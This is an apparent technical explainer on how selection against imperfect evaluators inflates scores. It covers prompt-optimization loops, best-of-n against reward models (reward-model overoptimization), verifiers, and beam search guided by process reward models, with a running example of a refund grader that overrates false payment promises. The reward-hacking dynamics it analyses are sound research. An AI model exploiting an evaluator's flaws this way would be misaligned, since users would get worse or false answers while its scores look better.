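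ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on small Qwen models with 40 reused items, and checked each accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 percent brought no improvement on the 120 items. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72 percent of which were useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered ones.

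Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with other strict rules over whole runs, and none of those rules did better overall. A standard significance test at the 5 percent level reduced the true gain on TREC by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With 16 items, this test accepts a rewrite that spoils no answers only if it corrects at least five. It accepted three rewrites across 16 TREC runs, so most runs ended with the one-sentence instruction they started with.

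Another rule picked the best rewrite on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that chance could explain. The most sophisticated rule used pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, then shrank each measured gain accordingly. It ended 2.1 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from −4.3 to 0.1.

The same rule had worked on isolated decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28, mainly because the rule accepted a rewrite 8 percent of the time instead of 44 percent. In a whole run, lock-in may already do much to limit acceptances, and a strict rule risks rejecting the first rewrite, which is often the most valuable. Hu and Tang did not test the published betting rule in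 the pre-registered runs. With 16 items, it could rarely accept a rewrite, because it needs at least eight wins even without a loss.

### Prompt optimizers

Developers can also use ready-made optimizers, which make more use of each score than a greedy loop. GEPA has a language model read the system's failures and revise the prompt. It keeps a pool of prompts that do best on different validation items, builds on those, and returns the one with the highest average score. MIPROv2 writes most of its candidate prompts in advance and then searches among them.

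Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 single-item evaluations, GEPA's validation score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the true gain was 1.2. With 256 validation items, the implied and true gains differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2's validation scores with 16 items overstated its gains by 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77. The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets, so these findings are not evidence against its published gains.

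The comparison between the two optimizers helps show whether directed search finds more error. Hu and Tang applied their formula to each optimizer's pool as if the candidates in it were independent. After 2,250 evaluations with 16 validation items, GEPA had 91 prompts in its pool, for which the formula predicts an overstatement of 14.1 points on TREC. The actual overstatement was 26.5 points. Wherever GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, with higher ratios in the longer searches. For MIPROv2, whose candidates depend much less on earlier scores, the formula predicted 9.0 and 7.7 points, more than the 5.5 and 6.6 observed.

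One would expect this if GEPA combines prompts that scored well by luck on different items. But with only five runs per setting, the 26.5 has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the formula assumes normal errors, an assumption that fits scores on 16 items poorly.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a gain chance alone would produce. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a page of advice for the model and accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far. For each run, they took the score differences between the selected version and the original on each item, subtracted the average so that no true improvement remained, and gave the differences random signs. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had tried, kept the best, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table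 gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points, on questions that require combining several texts (HotpotQA) and on harder maths problems (MATH-500).

| Optimizer and task | Candidates | Median gain from chance | Observed validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
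| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last validation gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and only that one carried over to new items. This comparison with chance is rough because the simulation treats candidates as independent, while the optimizer builds each candidate on earlier ones. A large validation gain can also fail to carry over. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but performance on new questions fell by 3.2 points.

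### Measuring the result on unused items

Even if developers cannot improve the search, they can correct the final figure by scoring on new items. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a 16-item loop. In 151 such runs, the loops' own scores overstated the true gain by 10.8 points on average, and scoring on the 64 new items reduced that bias to zero.

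The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large compared with the average true gain of 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that telling apart gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items. They also tried shrinking the reported gains using only scores the loop had already produced. This removed most of the average bias but left errors of up to 8.5 points in the average for a single task and model, because the method cannot detect luck that all the rewrites share.

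Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate procedure called SIREN. After tuning, developers freeze a shortlist of candidates and randomly split a new set of items in half. They use one half to give each candidate a weight, then calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. They repeat this with ten splits and average the results. In tests with eleven open models on maths and law questions, the shortlist's highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method, while SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.2 points of that value.

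Much of that gap reflects a real difference in quality between the winner and the rest of the shortlist, rather than the optimizer's curse. The reference value weights candidates almost equally, giving one with five points more accuracy only 5 percent more weight. It is therefore close to the shortlist's average quality, and a winner that really is better than average also lands above it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes error with a difference in what the methods report. They also tested repeated sample splitting with a single winner in each split, and the results were 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. Subtracting these differences from the gap leaves about 0.7 to 0.9 points that come from choosing and scoring on the same items.

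### When thousands of random candidates did worse

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), a study of image classifiers, seems to contradict the claim that directed search is the more dangerous kind. The researchers looked for programs that alter training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them, so that a network learns better. For each of three image collections, they tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations. Two language models also wrote ten programs each, and another 270 each while being fine-tuned on earlier programs and their scores. Every program's score was the accuracy of a network trained with it for one pass through the data. The researchers then retrained networks for 20 passes with the ten best programs from each source.

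Random search initially had the highest score on two of the three collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but after 20 passes a program written by a language model led on all three. On CIFAR-10, the best random program was ahead by 61.2 percent to 59.7 percent at first and behind by 81.2 percent to 88.8 percent at the end. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to noise, which inflates the best of thousands of scores more than the best of ten.

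The scores were repeatable, so noise can't be the main reason. Scores from two different networks, trained separately for one pass on CIFAR-10, put the random programs in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.82 across the relevant range of scores. But among the 43 programs retrained on CIFAR-10, the score had almost no correlation with accuracy after 20 passes. This points to systematic evaluator error. Scoring after one pass favours programs that make the images easy to learn from at first. After one pass, unaltered images scored 58.3 percent and TrivialAugment, a standard method that alters images at random, scored 46.7 percent. After 20 passes, TrivialAugment was ahead by 80.4 percent to 76.6.

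The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of searching widely. The language models could write operations that the random search could not use, so their programs may simply have been better. With only ten programs from an untuned model, Shrestha and colleagues did not need to use the score to eliminate any before retraining. Retraining a random handful of the 6,000 would have separated these explanations, but they did not do this. Each result also comes from a single training run.

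The fine-tuned language models are the directed search in this study. Fine-tuning raised their best one-pass scores on every collection, by 6.8 to 17.5 points. On the third collection, SVHN, where the one-pass score predicted later accuracy well, both models' best programs also did better after 20 passes. On CIFAR-100, the score barely predicted later accuracy, and the best programs from the fine-tuned models ended 5.7 and 9.1 points below the best from the same models before tuning, even though each fine-tuned model had written 27 times as many programs.

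## Best-of-n experiments: how fast selection finds a reward model's flaws

Best-of-n experiments isolate the effect of selection. The generator is fixed, so drawing more candidates doesn't change their average quality or average scoring error. If the highest-scoring candidate gets worse as n grows, selection alone is responsible. When a program instead writes new candidates in response to scores, both the pool of candidates and the choice among them change, so it is hard to tell which caused a bad result.

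Using a reward model as the evaluator simplifies the test further, because its errors are entirely systematic and measurement noise doesn't affect the result. Researchers also need only one batch of drafts to plot a whole curve. From 10,000 scored replies to one message, they can calculate the average result of picking the best of 2, 50 or 1,000 by averaging over all subsets of that size.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

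The experiment also requires the true value of each winning reply, and paying people to rate enough of them would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true value and called it the gold score. The model came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system that learned from human preferences.

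Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A smaller model's output is the proxy score. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote many replies to each of a wide range of instructions. For each instruction, the researchers selected the reply with the highest proxy score and used its gold score to measure its quality. An average reply scores zero on both scales, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

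One of the instructions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters, choosing from ten replies, picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Single questions give erratic results like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

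### The rise and fall of the gold score

It is possible to calculate exactly how far best-of-n moves a generator. Give each possible reply a rank u, the share of the generator's output that has a lower proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n, so selection multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, or log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

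KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This holds for any generator and any reward model, as long as ties are rare. Picking the best of 1,000 samples moves the output distribution 5.9 nats from the original generator, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it 10 nats. After the first few draws, each further nat multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.7.

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the winner, R, fits the formula

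R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The term αd is the gain expected from ordinary selection. The expected highest of n normal draws is about 1.3 times d when n is between 10 and 1,000, so if gold scores and errors were independent and normal, the gold score would rise almost in a straight line with d. The term βd² is how far the gold score falls below that line.

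The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the loss βd² cancels half of the gain αd. The net gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and, because KL is the square of d, four times as many nats. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls as the proxy score rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

Suppose the gold score peaks at 100 draws. The formula then gives the following gains.

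| Draws | KL, in nats | Gold gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 22% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 0 |

With such a reward model, selection starts to do harm after fewer than four nats, which is a small change to a generator. But the damage grows slowly with the number of draws. The firm with 1,000 refund drafts would have drawn ten times the best number and would still have 92 percent of the possible gain. It would need about 5 million drafts before the winner was no better than an average one. Its estimate of the winner's quality would become inaccurate much sooner, because the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Between 100 and 60,000 draws, the proxy score would rise by about two thirds while the gold score fell by 44 percent.

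Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 draws, the formula predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data would have been. They could not find an equally good formula for the proxy score.

Larger reward models led to better gold scores, and β fell smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

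The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters wrote better replies before selection and gained less from it than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. In this experiment, selection did not reach the reward model's flaws any sooner with the more capable generator. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither generator had learned from the proxy score before selection.

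Poor training data can make quality peak after far fewer draws. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about as much disagreement as real annotators show. The replies got worse beyond 16 draws, or 1.8 nats. In the 2024 paper's own test with a small amount of training data, they got worse beyond 32 draws, or 2.5 nats.

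### Why independent noise cannot cause the fall

With independent normal errors, as in the baseline, the expected gold score is a fixed positive share of the proxy score, so it cannot fall while the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues show that this also holds approximately for errors that stay within narrow limits. Since they observed the gold score fall, their reward models' errors must either follow another distribution or depend on the reply.

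They mostly blame the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection reaches replies unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The refund grader could have gone wrong in a similar way. If replies that named a payment date were usually more helpful, it may have learned to reward early dates without being trained on any reply with an impossible date.

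The gold score may keep rising, level off or fall as n grows, depending on how the chance of a good reply changes near the top of the score range. Gui and colleagues show that the winner's expected true value is the average true value at each rank u, weighted by n·u^(n−1). The curve of true value against n cannot have more turning points than the curve of true value against rank, so selection can turn harmful after a good start only if true value falls somewhere as rank rises.

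In this example, half of the refund drafts are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table gives the chance that a draft with a given score is good under four kinds of error. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional point. Cauchy errors have very heavy tails. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, except in the last column, where it is 1.5 for bad drafts.

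| Score | Normal | Laplace | Cauchy | Normal, wider for bad drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% | under 0.1% |

To reach a given high score, a bad draft needs an error one point larger than a good draft does. With Laplace errors, the larger error is always 2.7 times rarer, so the chance that a high-scoring draft is good levels off as the score rises. The other columns give figures for cases from the baseline. When errors have heavy tails, a very high score is uninformative about whether the draft is good. When errors are more widely spread among bad drafts than among good ones, a draft with a high enough score is probably bad.

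How soon this happens depends strongly on the difference in spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions that have right and wrong answers. They assume that each group's scores are normally distributed and that right answers score higher on average while wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right answer at roughly

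n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 draws. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best stopping point.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for cases where nobody knows which answers are right. They fit two normal curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. A firm could not rely on this rule if its grader systematically overrates false promises, because the bad drafts might have the higher mean.

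### Heavy-tailed errors and limits on KL

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training. Developers who train a generator on a reward model often penalize its KL divergence from the original generator, hoping that a small divergence can do only limited harm.

Suppose one refund reply in a million is no better than average but scores 1,000 points too high. If training makes such replies appear one time in a hundred, the average score rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08 nats, because the other 99 percent of replies have hardly changed. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.4 points.

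In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed error, some generators can score arbitrarily high under a KL penalty while producing output no better than the original generator's. With light-tailed error, the best generator under a weaker penalty can reach arbitrarily high true value. They also measure the tails of reward models and find them consistent with light-tailed error.

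If that is typical, rare, enormous errors probably don't cause the fall in gold scores. Errors that depend on the reply are a more likely explanation, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' account. But Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future sources of reward.

Tests with few draws can easily miss such errors. The best of n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a flaw confined to the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 replies will rarely show up in a test with 100 draws. Gui and colleagues simulated one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution under which the selected reply's true value must eventually fall back to the average as n grows. At 512 draws, the value still had not started to fall.

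### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data on the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used in training and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow.

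Their argument treats the true values of possible replies as independent normal quantities with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to any method of choosing:

- A chooser that stays within K nats of the generator can gain at most σ√(2K). This is the same kind of limit as the one Russo and Zou proved for selection errors, now applied to true value.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which some share p is relevant to a given message. They provide no information about any other reply, so the chooser can at best find the best of roughly 2pM replies. This gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

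The smaller of K and log(pM) is the binding limit. If K is well below log(pM), the developers have not used all the information in their data, and if K is well above it, the data contain no information to guide the further selection. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow with log(pM).

For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so setting K equal to log(pM) means about 2.7pM draws. If 1 percent of 30,000 comparisons are relevant to a refund message, that is about 800 draws. This is only an illustration, because p is a stylized quantity that a firm would struggle to measure. The safe number of draws might also grow only with the square root of the number of comparisons, rather than in proportion to it, because the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable contains √M where the upper limit contains M.

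Returns to extra data are small under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed generator wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they then selected from up to 8,192 replies, which corresponds to 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached at any number of draws.

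These peak gains were close to linear in √(log M). With the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the data from this proxy are not enough to tell whether the gains follow log M or its square root. With the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the pattern remained but the fit was slightly worse.

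The results support slow growth with data more strongly than the exact formula. They also do not explain overoptimization, because in the theory the gain levels off and never falls. The theoretical proxy gives an average score to any reply the comparisons provide no information about, so extra selection neither helps nor hurts. A real reward model can give such a reply a very high score. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find each peak, and a firm choosing its number of draws would not have that score.

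### Errors that the gold model shares

Both experiments measure true value with another reward model, the gold model. This makes thousands of comparisons practical, but any mistake that the proxy shares with the gold model counts as success. If both models gave high scores to promises of payment within three days, selecting for such promises would raise both scores, and the experiment would record an improvement even though customers would be paid late.

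Such overlap is likely because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues also used the same architecture for both models. They acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other and that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. A reward model trained on human judgments would also inherit the annotators' mistakes.

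The gold model can also be wrong about unusual replies that the proxy selects. From 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked one that described a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The fall in gold score could therefore overstate or understate the loss to users.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Maths and programming tasks avoid this problem when a reliable answer key or thorough tests can show whether an answer is right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early use of best-of-n on such tasks. The researchers trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, on solutions already marked right or wrong. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With enough training problems, this gave much better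 results than the generator alone. Choosing from 100 solutions amounts to 3.6 nats, so that much selection can be very useful.

More recent data suggest that selection rarely does harm on such tasks, at least with few draws. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving the same set of programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than average.

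With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the second draw onwards, and the losses at 32 draws ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can have this problem too. Accuracy did not clearly fall in the remaining combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because 32 draws amount to only 2.5 nats and the test would miss a peak at 100 draws.

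How a developer uses the reward model can also matter. On 500 maths problems, one reward model's accuracy peaked at 64 draws and then barely changed up to 256. When the researchers gave it the answers without the questions, the peak moved to 4 draws and accuracy fell by 6 points. Masking the question while keeping the usual conversation format mostly removed the problem, so the change of format may have lowered accuracy more than the missing question did.

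Gui and colleagues also tested a limit on the number of draws, which they chose using half of the questions and checked on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 draws. A firm could set its own limit in the same way, using a sample of replies whose true value it has established independently.

Some evaluators only pass or fail an answer, and the generator tries again until something passes. With a perfect verifier, a generator that can produce a right answer will eventually return one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that the usual verifiers for code and reasoning, such as unit tests and AI judges, also pass some wrong answers. This limits accuracy no matter how many attempts the generator makes.

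Suppose the verifier passes every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. The chance that an answer which passes is right equals

share right / (share right + 0.05 × share wrong).

If the generator is right 30 percent of the time, 90 percent of the answers that pass are right. On a harder question, where it is right 1 percent of the time, only 17 percent of the answers that pass are right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not change these percentages, because the loop stops at the first passing answer, right or wrong. Accuracy levels off here instead of falling because a pass-or-fail result does not rank the passing answers.

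### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

If reward models fail mainly on unusual replies, a firm can lower the scores of those replies before choosing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network. They train it on ordinary replies to predict the reward model's internal representation of each reply. Its predictions should be accurate for replies like those in its training data and poor for strange ones. The adjusted score is

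reward model's score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called pessimistic because it treats uncertainty about a reply as a reason to expect less from it.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter generator and up to 512 draws, or 5.2 nats. True value was whether the final answer was correct. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, then also applied it to MATH-500 and to varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws, in percent.

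| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the loss from about 8 points to 1.5 and also raised the best accuracy. The result did not depend on a precise choice of λ. A more powerful second network worked less well, even though it predicted more accurately. Yu and colleagues explain that it predicted unusual replies too well to flag them.

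The middle column shows that choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model's score, beat the reward model on every task. On the two harder tasks, it also beat the combination. The reward model's score therefore made selection worse on those tasks, and the penalty helped partly by outweighing it. Some of the benefit may come from rejecting answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the instructions on how to present the result, which makes it unfamiliar regardless of its arithmetic.

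Jinnai and colleagues use a related method that needs no second network. They raise each reply's score by its average similarity to the other replies, which favours those near the centre of the pool. The method did better than plain best-of-n in a wide range of their tests, though they measured true value with another reward model.

Both methods rely on mistakes being unusual. Yu and colleagues' second network learns from the generator's own output, so it gives little or no penalty to a mistake that the generator makes often. If a third of the firm's refund drafts promise payment within three days, that promise also makes a draft more similar to the rest of the pool. These methods protect against rare, strange replies that a reward model overrates, but much less against a common mistake that it misses.

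## Beam search and reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator

Best-of-n uses the evaluator's scores once, to choose among finished replies. Beam search uses them while the generator is still writing, and reinforcement learning uses them to change the generator itself. These last two are directed searches, so comparing them with best-of-n tests whether directing the search makes the evaluator's errors more harmful.

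The result depends on whether the two methods are compared after the same number of nats, at the same proxy score, or at the point where each search ends. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the best of 1,000 drafts scores 4.58 on average, half of it error, at 5.9 nats from the generator. A directed search that shifted the whole distribution of drafts along the gradient of the score would reach 4.86, the most that the √(2K) limit allows for the same 5.9 nats, and half of that score would again be error.

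So the directed search has almost no advantage per nat and none per point of score, but it can move the drafts much further than best-of-n can. Shifting them as far as the gradient step did in that example gives a score of 44.7, half of it again error, at a distance of 500 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10^217 draws to go that far.

### Beam search guided by step scores

An ordinary reward model scores a finished answer. A process reward model (PRM) also scores partial answers, by estimating after each step how promising the work so far is. Beam search uses these scores as follows:

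1. The generator writes the first step of N answers.
2. The PRM scores each partial answer.
3. The search keeps the w highest-scoring ones and drops the rest.
4. The generator writes several continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

The number w is the beam width. A search that dropped nothing before the end would be best-of-n.

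Suppose the firm's AI writes its refund reply sentence by sentence. The false promise "Your money will arrive within three days" scores higher than "Refunds take ten days", so the search keeps the drafts that include it. Once every remaining draft has the false promise, later scoring can't remove it, because the generator only adds sentences.

Whether this is worse than best-of-n depends on the kind of error. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and if it is sound so far, the next step has an 80 percent chance of keeping it sound. A single answer is then right 11 percent of the time. With enough computation for forty steps, a developer can either complete four answers and choose the one with the highest score, or write four versions of each step and continue from the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the noise in each score is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of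 1. The table gives the chance of a right answer.

| Average score of sound answers compared with unsound ones | Best of four whole answers | Best of four at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 22% | 48% |
| Equal | 11% | 11% |
| 1 point lower | 3% | 1% |

Choosing at every step strengthens whatever tendency the scores have, in either direction. Selection does no harm in the middle row, where the scores are pure noise, but it does in the last row, where the PRM overrates a common mistake each time it occurs.

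The first row agrees with *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis that finds that beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-n.

### How an overrated partial answer survives

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive a minimum for the risk at a single step. They call a partial answer viable if it can still lead to the right result. Choose any cutoff score. The search loses the right path if all the viable partial answers score below the cutoff and at least w of the others score above it. With independent errors, the risk is therefore at least

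P(no viable answer above the cutoff) × P(at least w non-viable answers above it).

Suppose twelve partial answers are non-viable, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff. The second factor is then 72 percent for a beam width of one but only 3 percent for a width of four, so a wider beam protects well against independent errors. But if all twelve contain the same mistake and the PRM overrates it equally in each, they exceed the cutoff together or not at all, and the factor is 10 percent at either width.

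The risk also compounds. A search with a 5 percent chance of losing the right path at each step still has that path 60 percent of the time after ten steps and 36 percent after twenty. This doesn't show that beam search does worse than best-of-n, because a generator writing without a PRM can also go wrong at each step, and often does so sooner.

Even a small bias in the scores can add up over a long answer. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a procedure that extends a single partial answer by choosing each next step at random, weighted by the verifier's scores. In their example, each step adds an *a*, *b* or *c*, and all answers without a *c* are equally good. The verifier is exact, except that it overrates partial answers ending in *a* by a small fraction ε. This raises the share of *a*'s in the output from one half to (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). With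 an ε of 10 percent and 400 steps, a typical answer contains about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, roughly one standard deviation too many. The excess, in standard deviations, grows with ε times the square root of the answer's length.

Their remedy is to let the program backtrack. At each move it may add a step or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. This also helps when the verifier's score doesn't fall until one step after a mistake, which is too late for a search that can't erase anything. If the scores of finished answers are exact, errors in the scores of partial answers do not affect which finished answers the program produces in the long run. Backtracking would not help the firm if its grader also overrates the finished reply.

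### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a limit on how many candidates a beam search should score at each step. They assume that one of n candidates is right, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that the noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from the noise. The right candidate is a single draw, so it gains nothing on average. The two are level when

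n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

This is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is 2σ, and 91 if Δ is 3σ. Dalal and colleagues conclude that searching more candidates than this is likely to make the output worse.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. When Δ equals σ, the limit is 3 candidates, yet with 16 the top-scoring candidate is still right 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. The formula gives roughly the number of candidates at which the best wrong score overtakes the right one, and selection can still beat a random pick beyond that number. Selection does harm only if wrong answers score higher on average or, as in the best-of-n formula by Yano and colleagues, their scores vary more.

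Their experiment is more informative than the formula. Three generators answered 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. At beam width k, the search generated k continuations of each of k partial answers, so at width four it chose among 16 candidates. One set of runs scored partial answers with a PRM trained on maths. The other scored them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generator finds a text, and kept those with the lowest perplexity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

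| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The same search raised accuracy with one scorer but left it flat or lowered it with perplexity. The two declines are uncertain, since the standard errors at width four are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If they are real, perplexity must make systematic errors, not just random ones, for instance by favouring fluent steps that are wrong.

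Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and incorrectly at width four. The wrong answers consistently scored higher. This is weak evidence of a special failure, because a search that selects for high scores will return high-scoring answers whether they are right or wrong. More usefully, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 percent of the selections they examined. A firm can check for such small margins without knowing the right answers. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ directly, so their formula remains untested, and they lacked the resources to test widths above four, where the PRM's errors might have begun to matter.

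### Beam search and best-of-n at the same budget

Joo and Klabjan compared the two methods using the same PRM and the same number of parallel answers. They also tested a version of beam search that penalizes similarity. It keeps the set of partial answers with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs),

where B reflects the likely size of the PRM's errors and the sum includes each answer's similarity of 1 with itself. Two identical answers incur a penalty of 2B and two unrelated ones a penalty of 1.41B. A near-copy of the leading draft therefore has to outscore a different draft by about 0.6B to take its place. In the refund case, this could keep a draft without the three-day promise alive until a later sentence settles the matter.

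The table gives accuracy in percent with 16 and then 64 parallel answers.

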